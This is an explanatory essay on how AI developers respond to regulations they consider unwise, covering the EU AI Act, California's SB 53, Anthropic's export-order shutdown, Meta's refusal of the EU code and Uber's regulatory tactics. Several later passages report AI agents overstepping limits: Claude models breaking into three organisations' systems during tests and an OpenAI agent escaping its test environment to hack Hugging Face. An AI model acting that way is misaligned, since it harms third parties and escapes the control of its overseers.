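# When AI developers defy regulation they consider unwise

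## What counts as defying a rule?

AI developers work under a growing number of laws and government orders, and they often disagree with them. Some obey but complain. Others sue, lobby, keep a product out of the country concerned or, more rarely, break the rule. In ordinary speech, "defiance" can mean any of these responses, but the legal position depends on who made the demand, whether it had the force of law and what the company did next.

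The best-known disputes involve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that perform these operations, and developers need it both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts the model weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

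Many kinds of public authority make demands of AI developers. Legislatures pass statutes such as SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Government departments issue orders to single companies on national security grounds. Data protection authorities impose fines, transport regulators require accident reports, and police and prosecutors seek user data. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a US case in which the government tried to identify a ChatGPT user from the prompts that person had typed, and also discusses demands to restrict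 what a model may generate. Armed forces and civilian agencies also buy AI, and set terms as any large customer does.

### Mandates, voluntary codes and contract terms

A mandate is a legally binding requirement or order from a public authority. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued one to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Making those transfers without a licence would have broken export law, whatever Anthropic thought of the reasons for the requirement.

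A company can decline to sign a voluntary code without breaking the law, as Meta did with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents the code as a tool for showing compliance with duties that the AI Act already imposes. It lists 21 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. A company that doesn't sign must still meet all the Act's requirements, but it gives up the easier way of proving compliance and, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, can expect more inspections.

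A contract term binds only a company that agrees to it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the department's wording on the company's behalf but conceded that the choice of contractor was the department's "prerogative". A supplier that turns down a customer's terms may lose the sale, but it has not disobeyed anyone, even when the customer is a government.

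These categories can shift, though, as when SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. According to the law's findings, the major companies already published safety frameworks as good practice. The statute now requires large frontier developers to publish them, comply with them and make no materially false statement about that compliance. Analysts at the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", yet it lets the state's Attorney General enforce a company's own promises. The EU's code could have undergone a similar change. Article 56 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. According to an online guide to the Act, a 2026 regulation has since changed the article's original wording.

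Government customers also have powers that private customers lack. By Amodei's account, the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private industry, and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a national security finding that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. It applied the label in March 2026, so a refusal that began as a commercial disagreement led to a formal legal act against the company.

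Informal requests are harder to classify. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that, ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that around the same time Washington "asked" OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. No law requires a company to grant such a request, but a company that knows an order may follow is less free to refuse than "asked" suggests.

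### From compliance to covert evasion

A developer that dislikes a mandate has roughly eight options. One is to comply. The companies that signed the whole EU code chose this option, at least on paper, because they accepted the Commission's preferred way of showing that they meet the Act.

Compliance under protest means obeying a mandate while publicly disputing it or challenging it in court. Anthropic's response to the Commerce letter is a clear case. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by that night the company had switched off both models for every customer because it saw no other way to ensure that foreign nationals were kept out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown and disputed the government's reasoning. The company understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, and argued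 that a narrow one did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks later.

A company that sues is asking a judge to remove the mandate, and it will normally obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the rule. xAI has challenged state AI laws in court. Anthropic sued over the supply chain risk designation, which Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said was not "legally sound". The department relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts have split over them. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge found one unlawful in August 2026 and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

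Lobbying for repeal aims to change the rule for everyone. When the EU code appeared in July 2025, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that companies had been attacking the bloc's digital rules as too burdensome and that a package of amendments might revise them. The EU amended the AI Act the following year, though the timing alone doesn't establish how much the lobbying contributed.

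A company can accept a rule but read it so narrowly that it doesn't cover the company's own conduct. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study a version of this called "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Avoision complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose and saves the company something. One of their examples concerns the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some degree of autonomy. A company could add a human reviewer on top of its software and argue that the product now only gives advice, so the Act no longer applies. The risk to the public may hardly change, because people tend to rely too heavily on advice from such systems.

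That definition assumes that everyone knows what the letter of the law requires, but often nobody does until a court has ruled. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) gives the example of Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied a tool to employers, but the court rejected this argument. A company that relies on a narrow reading of a law may therefore find out in court that it had been breaking that law all along.

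Withdrawing a product from the market puts it outside the rule's reach. The AI Act covers only systems and models with some connection to the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model out of the EU has no obligations under the Act for that model. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU. The effect on customers was much like that of Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, since the model was unavailable in both cases, but Anthropic was carrying out an order rather than avoiding one.

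Open defiance means publicly refusing to do what a mandate requires while it is in force. The best example among the cases Pi and colleagues assembled is Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. Several European data protection authorities have fined it, but it has largely avoided paying, and they have few means of collecting because it has no assets in the EU. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to a company with no office or clients in Europe. The authorities disagree and their fines stand, so the refusal still counts as open defiance.

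Covert evasion means breaking a mandate while appearing to obey it. Cruise, a self-driving car company, reported an accident to California regulators but at first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The accident's full severity came out only under outside scrutiny. Pi and colleagues collected their cases from public sources, which include only the covert evasions that were discovered, so their collection is a poor guide to how common covert evasion is.

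Companies also combine these responses. Some of the organisations that Pi and colleagues studied appealed against a regulator's fine and continued the disputed practice during the appeal. This counts as a lawsuit rather than open defiance only if the appeal suspends the regulator's order.

News coverage rarely makes these distinctions. O'Brien (2026) reported Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon as a refusal of the government's "demands" and a "public clash", although the two sides were arguing over contract language. Euronews used "rebuff" for Meta's decision not to sign a voluntary code. Anthropic did not give way to the Pentagon in February, but it obeyed a binding order within hours in June. Among the cases above, only Clearview and Cruise broke a mandate outright, and neither trains frontier models. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but the broader study points the same way.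 Across 43 disputes, Pi and colleagues found six recurring tactics: denying responsibility, playing down harm, restricting who may bring a challenge, defending the system, withholding information and conceding slowly. These are mostly ways of arguing and stalling, and none of the six is flat refusal of a binding order.

### Oliver's five strategies

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver proposed that organisations respond to outside pressure in five ways. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) summarises these responses and applies them to AI startups. Acquiescence is conforming, and compromise is balancing conflicting pressures. Avoidance includes disguising a failure to conform, while defiance is open rejection. Manipulation is an attempt to co-opt or control the source of the pressure.

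| Response to a mandate | Does the developer obey it? | Nearest of Oliver's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Yes | Acquiescence |
| Compliance under protest | Yes | Acquiescence in conduct, defiance in speech |
| Lawsuit | Normally, until a court rules | Defiance |
| Lobbying for repeal | Normally, until the rule changes | Manipulation |
| Narrow reading | On its own interpretation | Avoidance or compromise |
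| Market withdrawal | The mandate no longer applies | Avoidance |
| Open defiance | No | Defiance |
| Covert evasion | No | Avoidance |

The two schemes differ because Oliver ranked responses by how actively an organisation resists, and paid less attention to whether it breaks the law. She was writing about all kinds of pressure, including professional norms and investors' expectations, much of which has no legal force. Her scheme therefore treats disguised non-conformity as one of the milder responses, whereas a regulator would consider it one of the worst because it adds deception to the breach. She ranks manipulation as the most active form of resistance, though it includes lobbying a legislature, which is normally legal. Her category of "defiance" includes both a company that obeys an order while challenging it in court and one that ignores the order.

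Oliver also predicted that organisations would resist a demand more when it has little legal coercion behind it. This fits two of the AI cases, as Meta flatly refused a voluntary code, while Anthropic complied with an export order the same day. Clearview's unpaid fines are legally binding, but the coercion behind them is weak in practice because the European authorities have little means of collecting them. Oliver predicted, too, that organisations resist demands that conflict with their own goals, and Winecoff and Watkins's interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI companies give this some support. The entrepreneurs tended to welcome privacy law, which matched their own values, and had more mixed views of the US Food and Drug Administration's process for approving AI medical devices.

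### Unwise, unlawful or costly

A company considers a rule unwise when it thinks the rule will do harm or fail to achieve its purpose, even if the authority was entitled to make it. It considers a rule unlawful when it thinks the authority lacked the power to make it or skipped a required procedure. It considers a rule burdensome when obeying it would take time or money or drive away customers, whatever the rule's merits.

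Public statements tend to combine these objections. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that the EU code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the scope of the AI Act and would "throttle" AI development in Europe. His complaint about scope concerns legality and his complaint about development concerns wisdom, although slower development would presumably cost Meta money as well. Anthropic's June statement also combines them. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent statutory process. It also warned that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, and apologised to its customers for the disruption.

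Outsiders can seldom tell which of the three objections drove a company's decision, because all three can lead to the same conduct and the board papers and legal advice that might separate them stay private. Companies also choose arguments to suit the audience. Judges can strike down an unlawful rule but have little power over one that is only unwise, so a company that thinks a rule unwise has a reason to argue that it is unlawful. Companies also win little sympathy by saying that a safety rule is too expensive. But compliance can be expensive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to the development costs of the systems it covers, compared with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for the most serious breaches.

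The most informative cases are refusals that lose money. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown, and put it at risk by holding to its two exceptions. A wish to save money doesn't explain that well, though the company may have expected a reputation for principle to help it win other customers or hire engineers later.

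## Why would a developer refuse a rule it could obey?

In *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984), Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds of company that disobey regulations.

An amoral calculator is a company that wants only profit, so it breaks a rule whenever it expects the gain to exceed the likely penalty. If most companies are like this, we should expect them to obey more when inspections and fines increase, and to break a rule they consider sensible as readily as one they consider foolish when the expected gain and penalty are the same.

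The political citizen generally believes in obeying the law but makes exceptions when it considers a rule or an official unreasonable, so its conduct should vary from rule to rule even when the penalties are similar. An official who explains a rule or agrees to amend it should win more compliance from such a company than one who threatens a bigger fine, and heavy-handed enforcement may make the company resist more.

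Companies also break rules through incompetence, because managers don't know what the law requires or can't control what happens inside the organisation. AI developers can do this too. *AI Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes how three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic blamed a setup error that gave the models live internet access, although their instructions described a closed simulation. By the company's account, nobody there had decided to enter anyone else's computers. Technical help and better supervision do more than threats to address mistakes of this kind.

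Kagan and Scholz thought that each description suited some companies, and that a regulator should act as a police officer, a politician or a consultant depending on which one applied. It can be hard to know which role is needed. Anthropic thought the Commerce Department's June order unjustified, which should have tempted a political citizen to disobey, yet the company switched off both models the same day. It may have complied because it respects binding orders that it disagrees with, as a very law-abiding citizen would, or because it feared the penalties for breaking export law, as an amoral calculator would.

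### Changing the law as a business plan

Kagan and Scholz mainly studied how companies respond to existing rules. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) studied companies that enter a business knowing that the law is unclear or against them, and that make changing the law part of their business plan.

Barry and Pollman's best-known example is Uber, whose app connected passengers with drivers. In many cities this looked like running a taxi service without the required licences. According to a draft of their article (Barry and Pollman 2016), Uber launched without asking permission and relied on a favourable reading of the law. Companies in this position can argue that legislators never meant old rules to cover a kind of business that did not yet exist. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored a regulator's demand to stop. In France it continued its UberPop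 service after a new law made it illegal, and repeatedly paid its drivers' fines.

Uber also grew as fast as it could, which commentators called growing "too big to ban". It sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, because every new passenger was someone who might complain if a politician took the service away.

Uber then enlisted those passengers to lobby for it. When Virginia's motor vehicles department ordered the company to cease operating, it sent its users there the responsible official's contact details, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed a cap on Uber's growth. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car, then directed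 them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. In 2018, however, the city limited new licences for ride-hailing cars.

Uber paid fines as a business expense, like an amoral calculator, and insisted that its reading of the law was right, like a political citizen. Neither description explains why it moved so quickly. A regulatory entrepreneur needs to break or stretch the rule before officials react, and to win enough public support that officials change it. Barry and Pollman add that a credible promise not to enforce the law may satisfy such a company as much as a formal amendment. The company should lose interest in disobedience once it has a rule it can accept.

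Frontier developers are only partly regulatory entrepreneurs. Barry and Pollman contrast Uber with the US car makers that lobbied against stricter fuel efficiency standards to protect an already legal business from new costs. A developer that objects to the AI Act is in a similar position to the car makers, since the leading companies were selling models before the Act existed. Training on copyrighted works without permission is closer to what Uber did, because developers did it on a huge scale before courts had ruled on whether it was lawful. A company can be a regulatory entrepreneur in some of its activities and not others. Google, for instance, had a legal search engine when it began developing self-driving cars, which most states' laws did not yet provide for.

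*Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) covers a much wider range of conduct. Pollman uses the term for companies that challenge or subvert the law as well as those that flatly refuse to comply. Her examples in an earlier summary of the article (Pollman, 2018) include nineteenth-century brewers who defied prohibition, a cereal maker that broke regulations by printing health claims about fibre on its boxes, and technology companies that cited users' privacy when they refused government orders for assistance.

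Pollman concludes that the part of US corporate law that should discourage deliberate lawbreaking has largely failed to restrain companies. The law allows companies to form only for lawful purposes, and it denies directors who knowingly break the law the deference courts usually give to business decisions. But shareholders hold the right to enforce these duties, and they may not know about a breach or may be profiting from it.

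She suggests asking whether a company sought to change or clarify the law before officials acted against it, and whether it broke the law openly. Uber fought its political battles in public, but Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that it had also used a software tool called Greyball to identify officials and show them a fake version of the app. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favourable view of regulatory entrepreneurs, finding overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in what they do. Whether a company can be morally right to disobey is a separate question from why it does so.

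### Four motives in the AI industry

AI developers often say that a rule would make them lose ground to rivals, especially Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same officials that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri thinks this is a poor reason to drop safeguards. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by deregulating would probably be short-lived.

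A company that fears its rivals may refuse to do voluntarily what it would accept as a legal requirement. Suppose a developer thinks a 60-day delay would make its next model safer and be worth the direct cost. If it waits alone, competitors may take its customers, and the delay then costs more than it is worth. If every developer has to wait, that extra loss mostly disappears, so the company would support a law requiring the delay.

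In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. As The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said it might lengthen this over time. Competition would explain the gap, but so would reluctance to accept the delay he was recommending. American law cannot make Chinese developers wait, so even a supporter of strict rules has a reason to oppose rules that are too strict.

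A developer may also fear the precedent more than the order itself. Such a developer is likely to fight even orders it could easily obey, and to care a great deal about written procedures. Anthropic made this kind of argument in June when it warned that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument from outside the dispute. According to Faegre Drinker, he cited the emergency restrictions on Anthropic's models as proof that the industry needed predictable procedures and expert review. Google competes with Anthropic and stood to gain from the shutdown in the short run, so concern about what officials might do next explains his reaction better than a wish to see a rival in trouble, though he also had his own proposal to promote.

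Trade secrets are a more specific worry. xAI relied on them when it sued over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A company worried about trade secrets should object to publication but tolerate confidential inspection. Anthropic has agreed to give evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees, while keeping the right to require narrow redactions in what they publish (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Trade secrets may therefore explain some resistance to public disclosure, but they are a weaker reason to refuse all oversight.

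A developer's belief that a rule would make AI less safe is the hardest motive to check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against systems that others build carelessly or misuse. On this view, a rule that stopped only careful developers could leave everyone worse off. The argument is coherent, but any developer that considers itself careful can use it against almost any rule.

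Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is some evidence that he is sincere, because he gave a factual reason for his view and changed the view when the facts changed. But his company's circumstances had changed too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was by then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead generally has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up.

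### The rules developers say they want

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led, industry-funded organisation that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deception-related capabilities before release. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers under government supervision. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported that month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

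Two weeks after Hassabis, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The letter did not bind their employers.

The companies' leaders soon took similar positions. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, having democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At the end of the month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

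Amodei's November outline went further by calling for legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list its measures as compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the companies and the 60-to-90-day wait. Amodei also suggested letting the government stop a training run or hold back a release, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. The same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

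Most of these proposals would bind the company making them and its competitors, and would set out in advance what a developer has to do. The June order applied to one company and came without warning. A political citizen would prefer the proposals, and so would a company worried about rivals or precedents. Even an amoral calculator might endorse them, since it loses almost nothing by praising a law that may never pass. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

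David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term normally describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees, often by keeping out new competitors. Sacks's argument is about fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. If audits and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of revenue at a developer that brings in $10 billion and 20% at one that brings in $100 million. Sacks said a big laboratory with a single family of models could absorb such costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

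The strength of this objection depends on which developers a law covers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large frontier developers. A federal law with similar limits would spare most of the businesses Sacks had in mind, though a start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would eventually face the full cost. Exempting small models also has a downside. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise, which may end up with few safeguards.

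Sacks's argument is about the plan's effects, so it would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that in September Sacks had raised a different objection that does bear on motive, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Amodei answers that some forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. That explains why they cannot all agree to wait, but any one of them may still wait alone. Anthropic has done so to a limited extent, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that it used the time to strengthen security and monitoring.

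Sacks was also arguing from a general belief that AI needs little new regulation. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were becoming "a panic". Karpf distrusts the companies for the opposite reason and wants outsiders to have more power over them. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also objected to Amodei's comparison between METR's evaluators and supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties.

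### Signs of principle and of self-interest

A self-interested company can give the same reasons for refusing a rule as a principled one. Its conduct is therefore better evidence of its motive than its stated reasons are, at least when self-interest and principle would lead it to act differently.

A company's reason for objecting to a rule can become clearer when the government fixes the fault it complained about. Anthropic said in June that an order to block a model should come through a transparent statutory process. Congress could create such a process, and officials could use it to block a Claude model. Anthropic would then accept the result or dispute only the evidence if it had meant its objection, but it would find another fault with the procedure if it merely wanted to keep selling the model.

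The details of legislation will also help show a developer's motives. Requiring a wait before a new model can be used to help build the next one most disadvantages the developer whose models are best at AI research, whereas a general slowdown tends to keep the leader ahead. Anthropic's support for the wait would be more convincing if the company also backed a version that let its competitors catch up, and less convincing if its lobbyists sought exemptions that favored its own products. Lobbying disclosures and documents from lawsuits sometimes show whether a company argues for the same thing in private as in public.

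How a company responds when the same rule falls on a competitor is also evidence of its motives. Hassabis objected in July, when the restrictions applied to Anthropic. A developer that condemns an order against itself but welcomes an identical one against a competitor probably cares more about its market share than about the merits of the rule.

Anthropic will face its own test in January 2027. Amodei has said that the company will postpone training again if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It now has public shareholders, and its competitors are free to continue training. Another delay would therefore be hard to explain by profit alone, although the company might expect to recover the loss through a better reputation, as with the Pentagon contract.

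## What happens when AI companies refuse foreign regulators?

A developer can refuse a foreign regulator in ways that would not work at home. It can stop serving the country, or ignore the regulator if it has no office or bank account there for the authorities to reach. Meta faced almost no consequences when it declined to sign a voluntary EU code, but the social network X lost the Brazilian market for more than five weeks after it ignored the country's Supreme Court.

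### The EU's voluntary codes

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply. Kaplan complained that the code was uncertain and went beyond the Act, and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet reported that other large technology companies and the chief executives of European businesses had criticised the drafting process and wanted more time to comply.

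Meta could have rejected only part of the code. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already said a company could sign some chapters and not others. At the end of July, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions overreached. Meta presumably either objected to all three chapters or thought a complete refusal would make its point more forcefully.

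Neither company faced immediate consequences. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, so its warning of closer scrutiny had little force for the first year. The Commission did offer signatories more help. The AI Office, which supervises these models, promised to work closely with providers during that year, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, according to a Commission text carried by EUbusiness.

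In July 2026 Meta signed a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. This code helps companies meet the AI Act's duty to mark and label such content, a duty that became binding five days after Meta's announcement. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the other signatories. When it signed, Meta warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for companies, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

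Meta's decision to sign the labelling code is consistent with its refusal of the other code, which covers how a developer documents its models, respects copyright and manages serious risks. The labelling code covers what the models produce. Images, audio and video must carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and signatories must offer a free tool for detecting their marks. Meta had been working on labels since early 2024, so it probably had less to change.

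Staying outside the labelling code would also have been more awkward than staying outside the code for general-purpose models. As PPC Land explains, a company that complies with the labelling rules by other means has to convince market surveillance authorities in different member states that its method is adequate. A company outside the general-purpose code deals mainly with the AI Office.

### The AI Office's first requests

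The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and first used them on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, gives the August 24 date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date, as it reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) did not cover the requests until September 1.

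Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

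Unlike the codes, these requests are mandatory. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require the developer to take specific measures.

It is hard to tell whether companies that refused the code have been treated more harshly, because the Commission has not published a list of the companies that received its requests. Virkkunen said the Commission had written about copyright to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some providers received no request about security because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Neither explanation mentions the code, but the AI Office had promised its closest cooperation to signatories, so a company that signed may have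 had a better chance of settling questions informally. The Commission still describes these informal discussions as its "first tool of choice".

Meta has not visibly fared worse for refusing to sign the code in the Commission's response to a series of security incidents in 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen referred in a speech on October 9 to incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Commission's publicly known inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, although the incidents may have differed in seriousness.

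In a separate case, the Commission preliminarily found on July 10, 2026 that the addictive design of Meta's Instagram and Facebook broke the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. That case concerns infinite scrolling and recommendations, so it is poor evidence that the Commission is punishing Meta over the AI code.

Companies outside the code now need their own proof of compliance ready. Mätzler writes that the August requests assumed that a provider had either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. This burdens Meta and, to a lesser extent, xAI, but large companies can bear it.

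### A model that escapes during testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

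*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates those requests to October, but they may have been part of the August round. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), and the topics match those she had described in August. When the August requests became public, the Commission would not say whether the two companies had received them (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*).

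The companies could dispute the Commission's right to investigate, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes his view that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

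A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack on it affected customers in the EU.

Both readings have problems. Under Scannell's, the AI Office could not act on some of the most serious accidents until the developer released the model, even if those accidents had already harmed Europeans. The Commission's reading relies heavily on where the damage happens, which is weak evidence of whether the developer was still testing. The exemption in the 2024 text of the Act does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such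 testing as a trial that a developer sets up to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to leave the test environment.

The Commission's argument also fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU organisations. If none of the three organisations that Claude entered had a connection with Europe, the official's test might exclude that incident.

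The Commission could instead focus on what the companies did before the accidents. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would avoid the question of when an escaped agent enters the market, but the Commission would still have to explain why the research exemption did not apply. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. That makes it a little harder for OpenAI to argue that the Act does not apply to the incident, though it may have given notice as a precaution or because it had signed the code.

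By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly refused to cooperate. The Commission said it had received replies from both and was assessing them. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The companies could then comply under protest, answering the Commission's questions while arguing that the Act did not cover the incidents.

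### Leaving the market

On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in Europe. He was worried that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4, the model behind it, as high-risk systems with much heavier duties. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. On May 26, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

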